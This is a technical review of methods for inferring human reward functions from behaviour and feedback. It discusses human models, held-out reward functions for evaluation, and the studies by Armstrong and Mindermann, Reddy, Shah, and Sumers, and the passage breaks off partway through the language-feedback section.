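# Evaluating reward inference by testing generalisation to held-out reward functions

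## Reward inference and what a test can hold out

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from their behaviour or feedback. Researchers in robotics and machine learning work on it because people find it hard to write down what they want as an objective for a program, but can easily show what they want, compare options and comment. Every estimate rests on an assumption about how wants turn into behaviour, including how often people make mistakes. One way to test that assumption is to give people several goals that the experimenter knows, fit the assumption to their feedback on some of these goals, and check whether the method can infer a goal left out of the fit.

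A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how much a person wants them. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) used a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in the bottom-right corner. A marker moves from tile to tile and gains or loses points according to the colour it lands on. The reward function in this grid is a list of four numbers, say 0.8 for blue, −0.6 for red and 0 for the other two colours, and a path's score is the sum of the numbers for its tiles. Reward inference here means recovering the four numbers.

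### From wants to feedback and back

The evidence for those numbers is *feedback*. Someone can steer the marker to the goal (a demonstration), pick the better of two finished paths (a comparison), or make a remark such as "I think Yellow is bad". That remark comes from a teaching game with coloured shapes that Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) ran in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists more kinds, including rankings, corrections and numerical scores.

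None of this feedback measures the four numbers directly. A comparison between two paths that both avoid red gives no information about red. A demonstration reflects a person's skill as well as what they want, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would like a machine to adopt. To infer rewards from feedback, a researcher needs a *human model*, an assumed or fitted rule for how a reward function produces feedback, including errors.

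The same reward function can produce different feedback. In *Showing versus Doing* (a 2016 conference paper, posted online in 2026), Ho, Littman and colleagues built a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles, each colour either safe or costing two points. They told participants which colours were safe. Some participants played only for points and took efficient routes. Others knew that another person would watch their moves and then play a different grid. These participants made detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones would have done as well, and looped at the border between two safe colours. A model of efficient play fits the loops badly. Even so, a standard algorithm that assumes people play only for points recovered the rewards better from the participants who knew they would be watched, presumably because their paths touched more of the colours.

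The earliest work left no room for mistakes. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out to extract a reward function from observed behaviour that they took to be optimal. On that assumption, one careless step can rule out the true reward function altogether. Most later researchers have used a noisy-choice model instead, in which better options are more likely but never certain:

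P(option | reward function) = exp(β × reward of the option) ÷ [sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options]

The *rationality coefficient* β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the better option approaches 1. If path A is worth one point more than path B, the person picks A with probability 0.52 when β is 0.1, 0.73 when β is 1, and 0.99 when β is 5.

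Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this formula covers most kinds of feedback, as long as the researcher can state what the options were. In a comparison, the options are the two paths shown, and in a demonstration they are all the paths the person might have taken. Ghosal and colleagues instead treat each step of a demonstration as a choice among the available moves, and value a move by both its immediate reward and the later reward it leads to. For language, the options are the things the person might have said, and each utterance stands for the set of paths that would comply with it. Jeon and colleagues also justify the exponential form as the least committal distribution for someone whose choices are, on average, within some fixed margin of the best. The model is still in everyday use, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*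 (2026) adopts it as the "standard" one.

With Bayes' rule, a researcher can use the formula to infer rewards from choices. The researcher starts with a list of candidate reward functions and a degree of belief in each. After observing each choice, the researcher multiplies the belief in each candidate by the probability of that choice under that candidate, then rescales the beliefs so that they sum to one. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applied this approach to learning from demonstrations.

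Suppose two candidate reward functions start out equally likely, one scoring a blue path a point higher than a red path and the other scoring it a point lower. With β = 1, seeing the person choose blue raises belief in the blue-favouring candidate from 0.50 to 0.73, and a second blue choice raises it to 0.88. Ghosal and colleagues apply the same method to 1,000 candidates spread over the possible lists of four numbers. Their estimate is the average of the candidates, weighted by belief.

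The assumed β matters a great deal when people make mistakes. If a person prefers red but picks blue by mistake, a researcher who assumes β = 0.1 lowers the probability that the person prefers red only from 0.50 to about 0.48, while one who assumes β = 5 lowers it to below 0.01. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

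The formula is also ambiguous, because β and the rewards enter only as a product. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged, so choices alone cannot distinguish a careful person with weak preferences from a careless person with strong ones. Ghosal and colleagues deal with this by fixing the size of the rewards so that the squares of the four numbers sum to one.

Researchers use several models of human choice, and even those who accept the noisy-choice model disagree about which quantity goes into the exponent. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of two short driving clips. In one, a car speeds towards a wall but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The usual model adds up the rewards inside each clip and so favours the car about to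 crash. Knox and colleagues instead score each clip by how far it falls short of the best available driving. In a grid-world task, their model predicted real people's comparisons better, and optimising the resulting reward functions led to better behaviour. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) use a different formula for each kind of feedback. A rating, for example, depends on where the rater places the cut-offs between grades.

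Two researchers with the same feedback but different models of the human can infer different reward functions, and the feedback alone may not be enough to determine who is right.

### Known answers

If the wants are the participant's own, there is nothing to mark the estimate against. An *assigned reward function* gets around this: the experimenters choose the reward function and give it to the participant to act on. Ho and colleagues did so by naming the safe colours and paying two cents a point. Sumers and colleagues gave each teacher one of 36 ways of attaching values to shapes and colours. The inference program does not have access to the assigned function, but the experimenters do, and they can compare it with the program's estimate. (People may pursue an assigned goal differently from one of their own, an issue that needs separate treatment.)

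Assigned reward functions can also be used for *calibration*, which means fitting the human model to feedback given for known reward functions. When the rewards are known, β is the only unknown in the noisy-choice formula. Suppose someone makes ten comparisons, in each of which one path is worth one point more, and picks the better path eight times. The best-fitting β makes the formula yield 0.8, so β is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The researcher can then use this β for feedback whose reward function is unknown.

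Ghosal and colleagues say they chose this procedure for its simplicity rather than its practicality, since it requires getting a person to adopt a given reward function. They add that one could also fit β without known rewards, by averaging over the candidate reward functions. That would avoid the artificial goals, but the estimate of β would then depend on the same uncertain beliefs about rewards that it is supposed to improve.

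### Cross-validation

A human model usually scores well on the feedback used to fit it. Lei (2025) explains in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* that noise in the data affects both the fit and the score, so error on the fitting data tends to be lower than error on new data. The remedy is to fit the model on one part of the data and score it on another. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, trace this to a 1931 psychology study by Larson.

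A single split wastes data because the test part is never used for fitting. Cross-validation avoids this by rotating the parts. With fifty comparisons, a researcher might make five groups of ten, fit on forty comparisons, test on the remaining ten, and repeat until each group has been the test set once. Each round is a *fold*, and the final score is the average over folds. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case, with fifty folds that each test one comparison. Stone, Allen and Geisser introduced it independently in 1974 and 1975.

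Leave-one-out keeps nearly all the data for fitting, which helps when data are scarce. But any two folds share almost all their fitting data, so their scores are not independent. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) warn against treating the spread between folds as if it were a margin of error from separate experiments.

The more important decision is what counts as one unit when splitting the data. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 short brain-wave recordings from 30 people. If recordings from the same person are on both sides of the split, the test measures performance on new recordings from people already in the training data. For a claim about new people, there are 30 units, not 600, and the researcher has to hold out all of a person's recordings together. Adding folds or repetitions does not fix a split made at the wrong level. Their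 rule is to hold out whatever will be new when the model is used.

### Choices, people or reward functions

In a reward-inference experiment, each person works on several reward functions and makes several choices for each. A test can hold out some of the choices, reward functions or people.

The easiest test holds out *further choices under the same reward function*. The researcher infers the four numbers from forty comparisons and predicts ten more by the same person. Success shows that the reward estimate and the human model together predict behaviour of this kind, but not that either is right, because an error in one can hide an error in the other. For example, a player who looks only one step ahead may refuse to cross a narrow strip of red to reach a large field of blue. A model that assumes full foresight can still fit these refusals by making red far worse than it is, and its predictions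 for similar choices may be accurate. The exaggerated penalty for red would cause trouble only when someone used it to plan a different route.

Holding out *new people* means fitting the human model on some participants and testing it on others. Success is evidence that people err in similar ways, in which case a designer could build one human model into a product without calibrating it for each user. But if the new people work on the same reward functions as the old ones, a flexible program can pass the test without learning much about people. Ho and colleagues used only eight reward functions, one for each way of making three colours safe or dangerous. A program trained on paths for all eight could learn to recognise which one a path belongs to. It might then do very well on a new participant but fail on a ninth reward function, such as one that makes cyan mildly rewarding.

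The central case for reward inference is a *held-out reward function*, which the method must infer using a human model fitted without that function's feedback. The researcher fits β (or a richer human model) on the feedback for the other reward functions, uses it to infer the held-out one from its feedback, and compares the estimate with the assigned reward function. *Leave-one-reward-out* repeats this for each reward function and averages the results, as Ghosal and colleagues did with seven people. In real use the person's reward function is unknown, so a human model that works only for the goals it was fitted on is useless. Success on this test is evidence that the model has captured something about the person that stays the same when the goal changes.

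The difficulty of the test depends on the human model. A model with a single noise parameter β cannot memorise reward functions, so the test mainly checks whether one noise level suits several goals. A large neural network could memorise them, and testing it on a held-out reward function is the main protection against that.

Three qualifications apply to this kind of success:

- "Held out" refers to the fit and not to the list of candidates. Bayes' rule can never raise a belief that starts at zero, so the held-out function, or something close to it, must be among the candidates from the beginning. A want that nobody thought to put on the list, such as a preference for symmetrical paths, is unseen in a much stronger sense.
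- The held-out function may closely resemble the others. If one leaves out any of the eight functions of Ho and colleagues, the remaining seven still include every colour as safe and every colour as dangerous, and only the combination is new. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) raises the same concern about leave-one-out in general, which can end up testing interpolation, and proposes holding out a whole group of informative neighbours.
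- The same people usually appear on both sides of the split. A claim about new goals of new people requires holding out both at once.

### Two ways to score an inferred reward function

*Normalised regret* measures what it costs to act on the estimate. It is the share of achievable reward, above what random behaviour earns, that is lost by acting on the inferred reward function. Ghosal and colleagues compute it as

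regret = 1 − (inferred − random) ÷ (best − random)

where all three amounts are points under the true reward function. "Best" is what an agent earns by planning with the true function, "inferred" what it earns by planning with the estimate, and "random" what it earns by moving at random. If the best is 100, random movement earns 20 and the inferred function leads to 80, then regret is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. A score of 0 means that nothing was lost, and 1 means that the estimate was no better than moving at random. The score can exceed 1: an estimate that leads to only 10 points has a regret of 1.125. It also becomes erratic when random movement is nearly as good as the best plan. With a best of 100 and a random score of 98, an estimate that earns 97 has a regret of 1.5, although it loses only three points.

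*Squared error* is the sum of the squared differences between the true and inferred values of the four colours.

Regret and squared error can disagree because behaviour depends on the relative size of rewards, not their absolute size. Suppose the true values are 0.8 for blue, −0.6 for red and 0 for the rest, and the estimates are 0.4, −0.3 and 0. Every path keeps its rank, so regret is zero, yet the squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a small error can also come with high regret. If all the rewards are tiny, reversing every sign changes the numbers very little but turns the best path into the worst.

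Ghosal and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their simulations. When they assumed a β below the true one, squared error rose but regret stayed about as good as with the correct β. Their explanation is that adding a constant to every reward can leave behaviour unchanged, which holds exactly when all paths have the same number of steps. Shrinkage probably also contributes, because a low β spreads belief over many candidates, and averaging candidates that point in different directions gives smaller numbers, as with the halved values above.

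Some distance measures ignore such harmless differences. Gleave and colleagues (2020) proposed one, EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* and proved that a small EPIC distance guarantees a small regret for optimal behaviour. Skalse and colleagues consider that guarantee too weak and propose a family of measures that bound the worst-case regret from above and below.

For a small grid, regret is the more natural score, because people usually infer a reward function in order to act on it and a computer can find the best path exactly. In larger tasks, the score also depends on how well the agent is trained. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained agents in a simulated running task while learning the reward function alongside them, then froze that function and trained new agents on it. Training the original agents for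 longer raised their true score but lowered that of the new agents, so how good the learned reward function appeared depended on which agents were scored.

Regret also depends on the grid used to measure it. A badly wrong value for red adds no regret in a grid without red tiles, though it would still increase squared error. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave the reward function ambiguous, and it measures regret in environments held out from the teaching.

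## Why researchers began to fit human models on known rewards, 2018 to 2019

Reward inference needs a human model, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing someone's behaviour, for however long, is not enough to work out both what they want and how they go wrong. Their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, meant that researchers needed information from somewhere other than behaviour. In 2018 and 2019, two teams at the University of California, Berkeley, tried using tasks for which they already knew the reward function.

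### Behaviour alone does not separate goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The reward function r is what the person wants. The *planner* p, their version of a human model, is the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. Together, p and r produce the person's *policy* π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. Any pair of p and r for which p(r) = π is a possible explanation of the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so further observation could add nothing.

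Any reward function r is consistent with an observed policy π if the planner p, which maps rewards to policies, is unknown. This is because p could ignore its input and always return π, so that p(r) = π for every r. For example, someone who walks to the blue tiles and avoids the red ones may want blue, but they may also want red, or nothing at all, and walk to blue regardless.

Most people would dismiss a planner like that, but there is a more troublesome one. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with a reward function what p would do with its negative, so that (−p)(r) = p(−r). The two minus signs then cancel:

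(−p)(−r) = p(r) = π

A perfect maximiser of a reward function r and a perfect minimiser of −r behave identically in every grid. Suppose r gives 0.8 for each blue tile and −0.6 for each red tile, and one path crosses two blue tiles while another crosses a single red tile. Under r the paths are worth 1.6 and −0.6, so the maximiser takes the blue one. Under −r they are worth −1.6 and 0.6, so the minimiser, who seeks the lowest score, also takes the blue one. A machine that mistook the maximiser of r for a minimiser of −r, and tried to help by maximising −r, would choose the red tiles.

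The noisy-choice formula has the same symmetry, since changing the sign of both β and the rewards leaves every prediction unchanged. Researchers rule out a negative β before they start. Few people would object to this assumption about the person, but no observed choice could have established it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a case in which neither explanation is absurd. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand, yet both lead her to call. They concede in a footnote that an observer could in practice tell which one Alice has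 by watching her in other circumstances, such as a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, but add that people who judge each other this way are already making many assumptions.

This ambiguity is worse than the one between β and the size of the rewards, which leaves the best path unchanged. Adding more environments does not help, because an unrestricted planner can match the person's behaviour in all the grids at once. More environments do help when the person is known to be optimal, since each new grid reveals a little more about what that person wants.

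When several theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also tried this, measuring the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so (−p, −r) is about as simple as (p, r). The planner that always returns π, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, is close to the simplest pair that fits, because any such pair must contain enough information to generate π. They also argue that the pair most people would find reasonable is more complex than these, since it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies. This last claim is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, but the result about minus signs does not depend on it.

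They conclude that reward inference needs *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions about the reward function or the planner that observation alone cannot supply. The usual one is that people are optimal apart from random noise. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites two later results on the effects of getting such assumptions wrong. The first is a 2022 proof by Skalse and Abate that a wrong human model almost always leads to a wrong reward function. The second is a 2023 result by Hong and colleagues that, in tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards.

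### How a known reward breaks the tie

An experimenter can get the missing information by assigning the reward function. Suppose the experimenter tells a participant that blue is worth 0.8 and red −0.6, and the participant walks to blue. A maximiser would do that, while a minimiser would walk to red. Because the experimenter has fixed the sign of r, the participant's choice determines the sign of p.

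The experimenter needs a second known reward function to exclude the planner that always returns π. They keep the same grid but make cyan worth 0.8 and blue −0.6. If the participant then walks to cyan, their behaviour depends on the reward function, and a fixed habit of walking to blue cannot explain it.

The participant then does a third task whose reward function the experimenter does not know. The experimenter fits p on the first two tasks, then looks for the r that makes p(r) match the new behaviour. This works only if the participant plans in the same way on all three tasks. If the participant maximises reward on the first two and minimises it on the third, the fitted p and inferred r can match all the behaviour, but r will have the wrong sign. Known rewards let the researcher avoid assuming what a person's errors are, but the researcher must still assume that those errors stay the same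 from task to task.

In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah, who led one of the two Berkeley studies, said that that assumption has no clear formal meaning. One can always define a single planner that behaves quite differently in different environments and call it "the same planner". According to Shah, researchers really assume that some reasonable or simple planner covers all the tasks.

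Simplicity alone could not choose between p and −p, but it is more useful once some rewards are known. The known rewards exclude −p, and simplicity then favours "maximise" over "maximise on these two tasks and minimise on all others", which takes longer to describe. In practice, researchers impose simplicity by using one limited model for every task. One Berkeley team used a single set of beliefs about the controls, and the other used a single neural network. Ghosal and colleagues later fitted only β.

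The experimenter also has to assume that the participant adopted the assigned reward function. Paying participants for points helps, but twice the money is not always worth twice as much to them. Filan mentions that economics experiments address this by paying in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of the prize, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who weighs outcomes by their probability.

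### Why the tested reward has to stay out of the fit

In real use, the reward function being inferred cannot have been used to fit the human model, so a score on a reward function that was used is misleading. In an extreme case, suppose there are four candidate reward functions, equally likely at the start, and the participant chooses among four options at each move. The experimenter assigns r₁ and fits a very flexible human model to the resulting path, which the model stores. Under r₁ it predicts the participant's exact moves with probability 1, and under any other candidate it gives every move a probability of ¼.

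If the experimenter now tests the method on r₁, the participant repeats the path and the method must infer the reward function from it. The probability it assigns to r₁ rises from 0.25 to 0.57 after one move, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three. The method looks excellent, although its human model contains nothing about how the participant turns wants into moves. New behaviour under r₁ does not reveal the problem, because the participant takes the same path again.

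A held-out reward function reveals this immediately. If the participant acts on r₂ instead, the first move that departs from the stored path rules out r₁. The other three candidates then each have a probability of one third, and further moves don't change that.

Less flexible models store less, but they can still pick up peculiarities of the rewards used for fitting. For example, if the valuable tiles in the known task are all on the left, and the participant tends to drift left for reasons unrelated to colour, the fitted model will overrate the participant's skill. On a new task with the valuable tiles on the right, the method will treat the same drift as a skilled player's deliberate choice and infer that the participant likes whatever colours are on the left.

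Testing on a held-out reward function also checks the assumption that the human model p stays the same when the reward function r changes. Testing on a reward function that was used to fit p cannot check this, because r does not change.

### Mistaken beliefs about the controls

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied people who plan sensibly but are wrong about what their actions do. For example, a driver may underestimate how far a car will skid on ice. The driving looks careless, but it would have been nearly optimal if the car had skidded only as far as the driver expected. Reddy and colleagues call a person's beliefs about the effects of actions the *internal dynamics*.

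Their human model is a version of the noisy-choice model. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's long-run value according to the person's own beliefs:

Q(state, action) = average of [reward + γ × V(next state)] over the next states that the person expects

V(state) = logarithm of [sum of exp(Q) over all the actions in that state]

Here γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. On the training tasks, the researchers know the rewards and observe the actions, and their algorithm searches for the beliefs that make those actions most probable. Each task has its own Q, because each has its own rewards, but all tasks share one set of beliefs. A penalty keeps Q and the beliefs consistent with the equations. In principle, the algorithm could also work with unknown rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the right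 beliefs too difficult to learn.

One training task is not enough to learn what a person expects their actions to do. The algorithm may infer that the person expects every action to lead straight to the best next state for that task, such as the target square. It might equally infer that the person expects whichever key they pressed to lead to the target and all other keys to lead nowhere. Such beliefs can explain behaviour on that task but are useless on the next, because they describe the task's reward function rather than the person.

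Such answers are much harder to defend when there are several tasks. In one simulation, Reddy and colleagues used a seven-by-seven grid in which any of the 49 squares could be the target and the user had four keys. From any square, the user has to press the same key for many different targets, and that key cannot lead straight to all of them. The learned beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks.

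Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that a user could be wrong about which key did what, but not about which moves were possible. This restriction helped when the simulated user had mixed up the keys in the same way everywhere, but its effect varied when the mix-up differed from square to square.

The reward-inference test used the same grid and a simulated user who had mixed up the keys, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Such a user can head away from a target while trying to reach it. Reddy and colleagues gave the user's moves to a standard inference algorithm and measured how much true reward an agent collected by acting on the result. The algorithm failed to learn the rewards under the usual assumption that the user knew what the keys did, but learned them accurately when given the fitted beliefs. A third method, which estimated beliefs and rewards together without any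 known rewards, did better than chance but much worse than fitting the beliefs first, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

The scores are averages over ten random tasks. Reddy and colleagues present their method as one for new tasks, but they do not say for this experiment whether the model had already been fitted on those ten. The experiment is therefore not a clean held-out test, although the risk of memorised answers is modest because the beliefs concern keys and squares rather than targets.

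In their study with people, Reddy and colleagues inferred players' beliefs about a game's physics, not their rewards. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be at any of nine sites, which gave nine tasks with known rewards. Each participant played 45 games without help and 45 with it, in an order that varied between participants. The beliefs were fitted to the unassisted games, five for each site. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random settings of the physics, such as engine power and game speed, and looked for those under which the play made the most sense. Game speed mattered most, as people played as if the game were slower than it was, and they often crashed.

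The assistance program used the fitted beliefs to work out where a player expected the craft to go next, then chose the thruster action that would bring it closest to that position. Players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often with this help (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The program needed only the player's intended next position and never estimated a reward function.

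Reddy and colleagues did not hold out any landing sites either, since they used all nine for fitting. They did partly hold out people. Some participants played the assisted games first, so the program could not rely on their own unassisted play and instead used beliefs fitted to the pooled games of earlier participants. Reddy and colleagues later fitted each participant's own games separately and checked that the result was the same. This is some evidence that new players make the same error as earlier ones at familiar sites, but it is little evidence about new goals.

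The players may not have held mistaken beliefs about the physics at all. People who understood the physics but reacted slowly might play much the same way. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might make landing easier whatever the player believes. Reddy and colleagues themselves suggest that people may know how things move but plan with a simplified model because accurate planning is too demanding.

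### Learning the whole planner

Reddy and colleagues assumed that people's errors came from false beliefs about the controls. If a researcher assumes the wrong kind of error, the inferred reward function can be badly wrong. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student underestimated the work, as people often do. A researcher whose human model allows only for excessive short-term focus might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

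The noisy-choice model does not solve this, because it treats errors as random. Shah explained to Filan that if someone makes the same mistake every time, the model would have to put it down to the same bad luck every time. It will infer instead that the person wanted the outcome. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data, without deciding in advance which biases it had. They considered three assumptions:

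- Assumption 1: the person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments.
- Assumption 2a: the person is close to optimal.
- Assumption 2b: the researcher knows the person's reward function for some of the tasks.

Assumption 1 is not enough by itself, since someone can minimise −r consistently across tasks. The researcher needs to add either 2a or 2b.

Their planner was a *value iteration network*. Value iteration is a standard way to find the best route through a grid by repeatedly updating the value of each square from the values of its neighbours. The network has the same structure, but training can adjust its internal numbers so that it plans in a biased way. It takes a map with a reward for each square and outputs the probability of each move from each square.

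The network is also differentiable, which means that a program can calculate how a small change to any internal number, or to any reward in the input, would alter the predicted moves. Algorithm 1, which relies on Assumption 2b, takes advantage of this in two steps:

1. Keep the known rewards fixed, and adjust the network until its predicted moves match the person's.
2. Freeze the network. For each task with unknown rewards, start with a guess at the rewards and adjust it until the frozen network predicts the observed moves.

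Algorithm 2 relies on Assumption 2a and needs no known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner on simulated tasks, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues used programs, which they call demonstrators, in place of people in all their experiments. The demonstrators moved around random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward, and they sometimes slipped sideways. One demonstrator was optimal and five were biased. The myopic one looked only a short way ahead. The overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping, and the underconfident one overestimated it. The other two gave too much weight to rewards close at hand. The "naive" one would set out for a large reward and then stop at a small one on the way, whereas the "sophisticated" one anticipated this and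 took a detour. Shah and colleagues added a noisy version of each of the six, for a total of twelve demonstrators.

For each demonstrator, Algorithm 1 was given 7,000 tasks with known rewards and had to infer the rewards for another 1,000. The test reward functions were therefore held out, though all 8,000 came from the same random procedure. The score is the reward an agent earns by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum possible. Acting on random rewards earns about zero on average in these grids, so a score of 90% corresponds to a normalised regret of roughly 0.1.

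Shah and colleagues compared these algorithms with networks trained to imitate an optimal or a noisy-choice planner, regardless of how the demonstrator behaved. They also tested an exact planner that modelled a near-optimal person, in place of a network. The table shows their reported scores averaged across demonstrators.

| Planner used to infer the rewards | Six noiseless demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
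|---|---|---|---|
| Network, learned with known rewards (Algorithm 1) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, learned without known rewards (Algorithm 2) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Network, assumed noisy-choice | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, assumed optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, learned with neither 2a nor 2b | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, assumed near-optimal | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

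The network learned with neither 2a nor 2b earned almost no reward, so the impossibility result matters in practice. Among the networks, learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. But on the six noiseless demonstrators, the network that assumed optimality did as well as Algorithm 1, even though five of those demonstrators were biased. Shah told Filan that success in these grids depended mostly on identifying the most rewarding square. A biased demonstrator that eventually reaches that square still reveals it, so the benchmark is not a demanding test of whether a method accounts for biases.

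Known rewards helped less than Shah had expected. Algorithm 1, which uses them, beat Algorithm 2 by only three points. That lead came entirely from the noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated demonstrators, on which Algorithm 1 scored about 99% and Algorithm 2 scored 76% and 77%. Averaged over the other ten demonstrators, Algorithm 2 was slightly ahead. Shah and colleagues think this is because Algorithm 2 starts from an optimal planner, which is already close to how most of these demonstrators plan, while Algorithm 1 has to learn planning from scratch. Known rewards should therefore help more with people who are further from optimal.

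Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was "dwarfed" by the loss from using a network. The network only approximates planning, and its errors carry over into the inferred rewards. For the optimal demonstrator, which has no bias to learn, the exact planner scored 98.1% and Algorithm 1 scored 86.9%, so the approximation lowered the score by about 11 points. The exact planner also beat Algorithm 1 by 5 to 15 points on each of the five noiseless biased demonstrators, even though it ignored the bias that Algorithm 1 had learned.

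The result is reversed with noisy demonstrators. On the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, Algorithm 1 scored 91.4% and the exact planner only 8.7%, presumably because the exact planner left too little room for random mistakes. An exact noisy-choice planner with a suitable β would have been a fairer competitor. Shah expected it to do better than the network version, but the paper has no score for it. The results support the word "dwarfed" only for noiseless demonstrators, which probably resemble people less than noisy ones do.

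The study's best evidence for testing on inferred rewards rather than predicted behaviour is a supplementary result. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and checked how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves. For the optimal demonstrator, the network learned with neither 2a nor 2b was the best predictor, getting 72% of moves right compared with 62% for Algorithm 1. Yet planning with its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted only 26% of moves, but planning with its inferred rewards earned 98% of the maximum. A researcher who tested only on further behaviour under the same rewards would have chosen the worst method for inferring rewards over the best.

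The networks have since become less of an obstacle. Schwarzer and colleagues reached near-ceiling scores on this benchmark with a network that infers rewards directly from behaviour. But Assumption 1 is still a strong assumption to make about people, who probably have different biases in different kinds of task, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

A study with people also could not collect as much data as Algorithm 1 used. The algorithm received each demonstrator's complete policy, which gives a move for every open square. At least half of the 196 squares in each grid were open, so a human participant would have to specify at least 98 moves in each of 7,000 tasks, or about 686,000 moves, before the researcher could infer a single unknown reward function. The Lunar Lander participants each played 45 unassisted games. With so little data from each person, a researcher has to choose a human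 model with far fewer unknowns than a neural network.

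## Language feedback tested on new rewards and new teachers, 2020 to 2022

Sumers and colleagues trained a small neural network on people's feedback from only 388 episodes of a game. They expanded the data by rewriting each episode for 36 reward functions, then tested the network on both reward functions and people absent from its training data. Two years later, in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) fitted a more explicit human model to remarks about flights.

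### A game with a teacher and a learner

Sumers and colleagues recruited 104 pairs of participants, each with a learner and a teacher, to play a game. The learner steered a robot around a screen with 20 coloured shapes, five in each corner. Each shape was worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the teacher could see the values. The learner had eight seconds to collect shapes, enough time to reach one corner. The teacher could then send chat messages for as long as they liked. Each pair played ten levels for a bonus that depended on the learner's score.

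An object's colour determined the sign of its value, and its shape determined the magnitude. For one teacher, pink objects might be good, with pink triangles worth 1 to 3 points and pink squares 8 to 10. The three colours and three shapes could each be assigned to their roles in six ways, which gives 36 reward functions. Each teacher had one reward function for the whole game. The hidden values on each level were the same for every pair and only the objects' appearance differed, so no reward function had harder levels than another.

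Teachers praised or criticised what the learner had just done in 63% of episodes, and described objects in 34%, as in "The light-blue squares are high valued". They suggested a particular move in only 6%, as in "Top left would have been better". Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved.

### Three programs that learn from remarks

Sumers and colleagues wrote three programs to take the learner's place. The "literal" program uses an existing sentiment tool to measure how positive a remark is, and then works out which objects the remark is about. Praise is about the objects just collected, advice about a corner is about the objects there, and a description is about the objects it names. The program's human model is

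sentiment = average value of the objects referred to + random error

The program updates its estimates of the values with Bayes' rule after each remark. It starts with an estimate of 0 for every value, with a standard deviation of 5, and assumes that the random error has a variance of only ½. The remark "I think Yellow is bad" has a sentiment of −16. If the program applies it to the three yellow shapes, its estimate for each of them falls from 0 to about −15 after this one remark.

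The "pragmatic" program adds two rules about what people leave unsaid. It treats a remark without clear sentiment, such as "pink circles", as positive. After each remark, it lowers its estimates for whatever the teacher did not mention, on the assumption that people talk about what is worth collecting.

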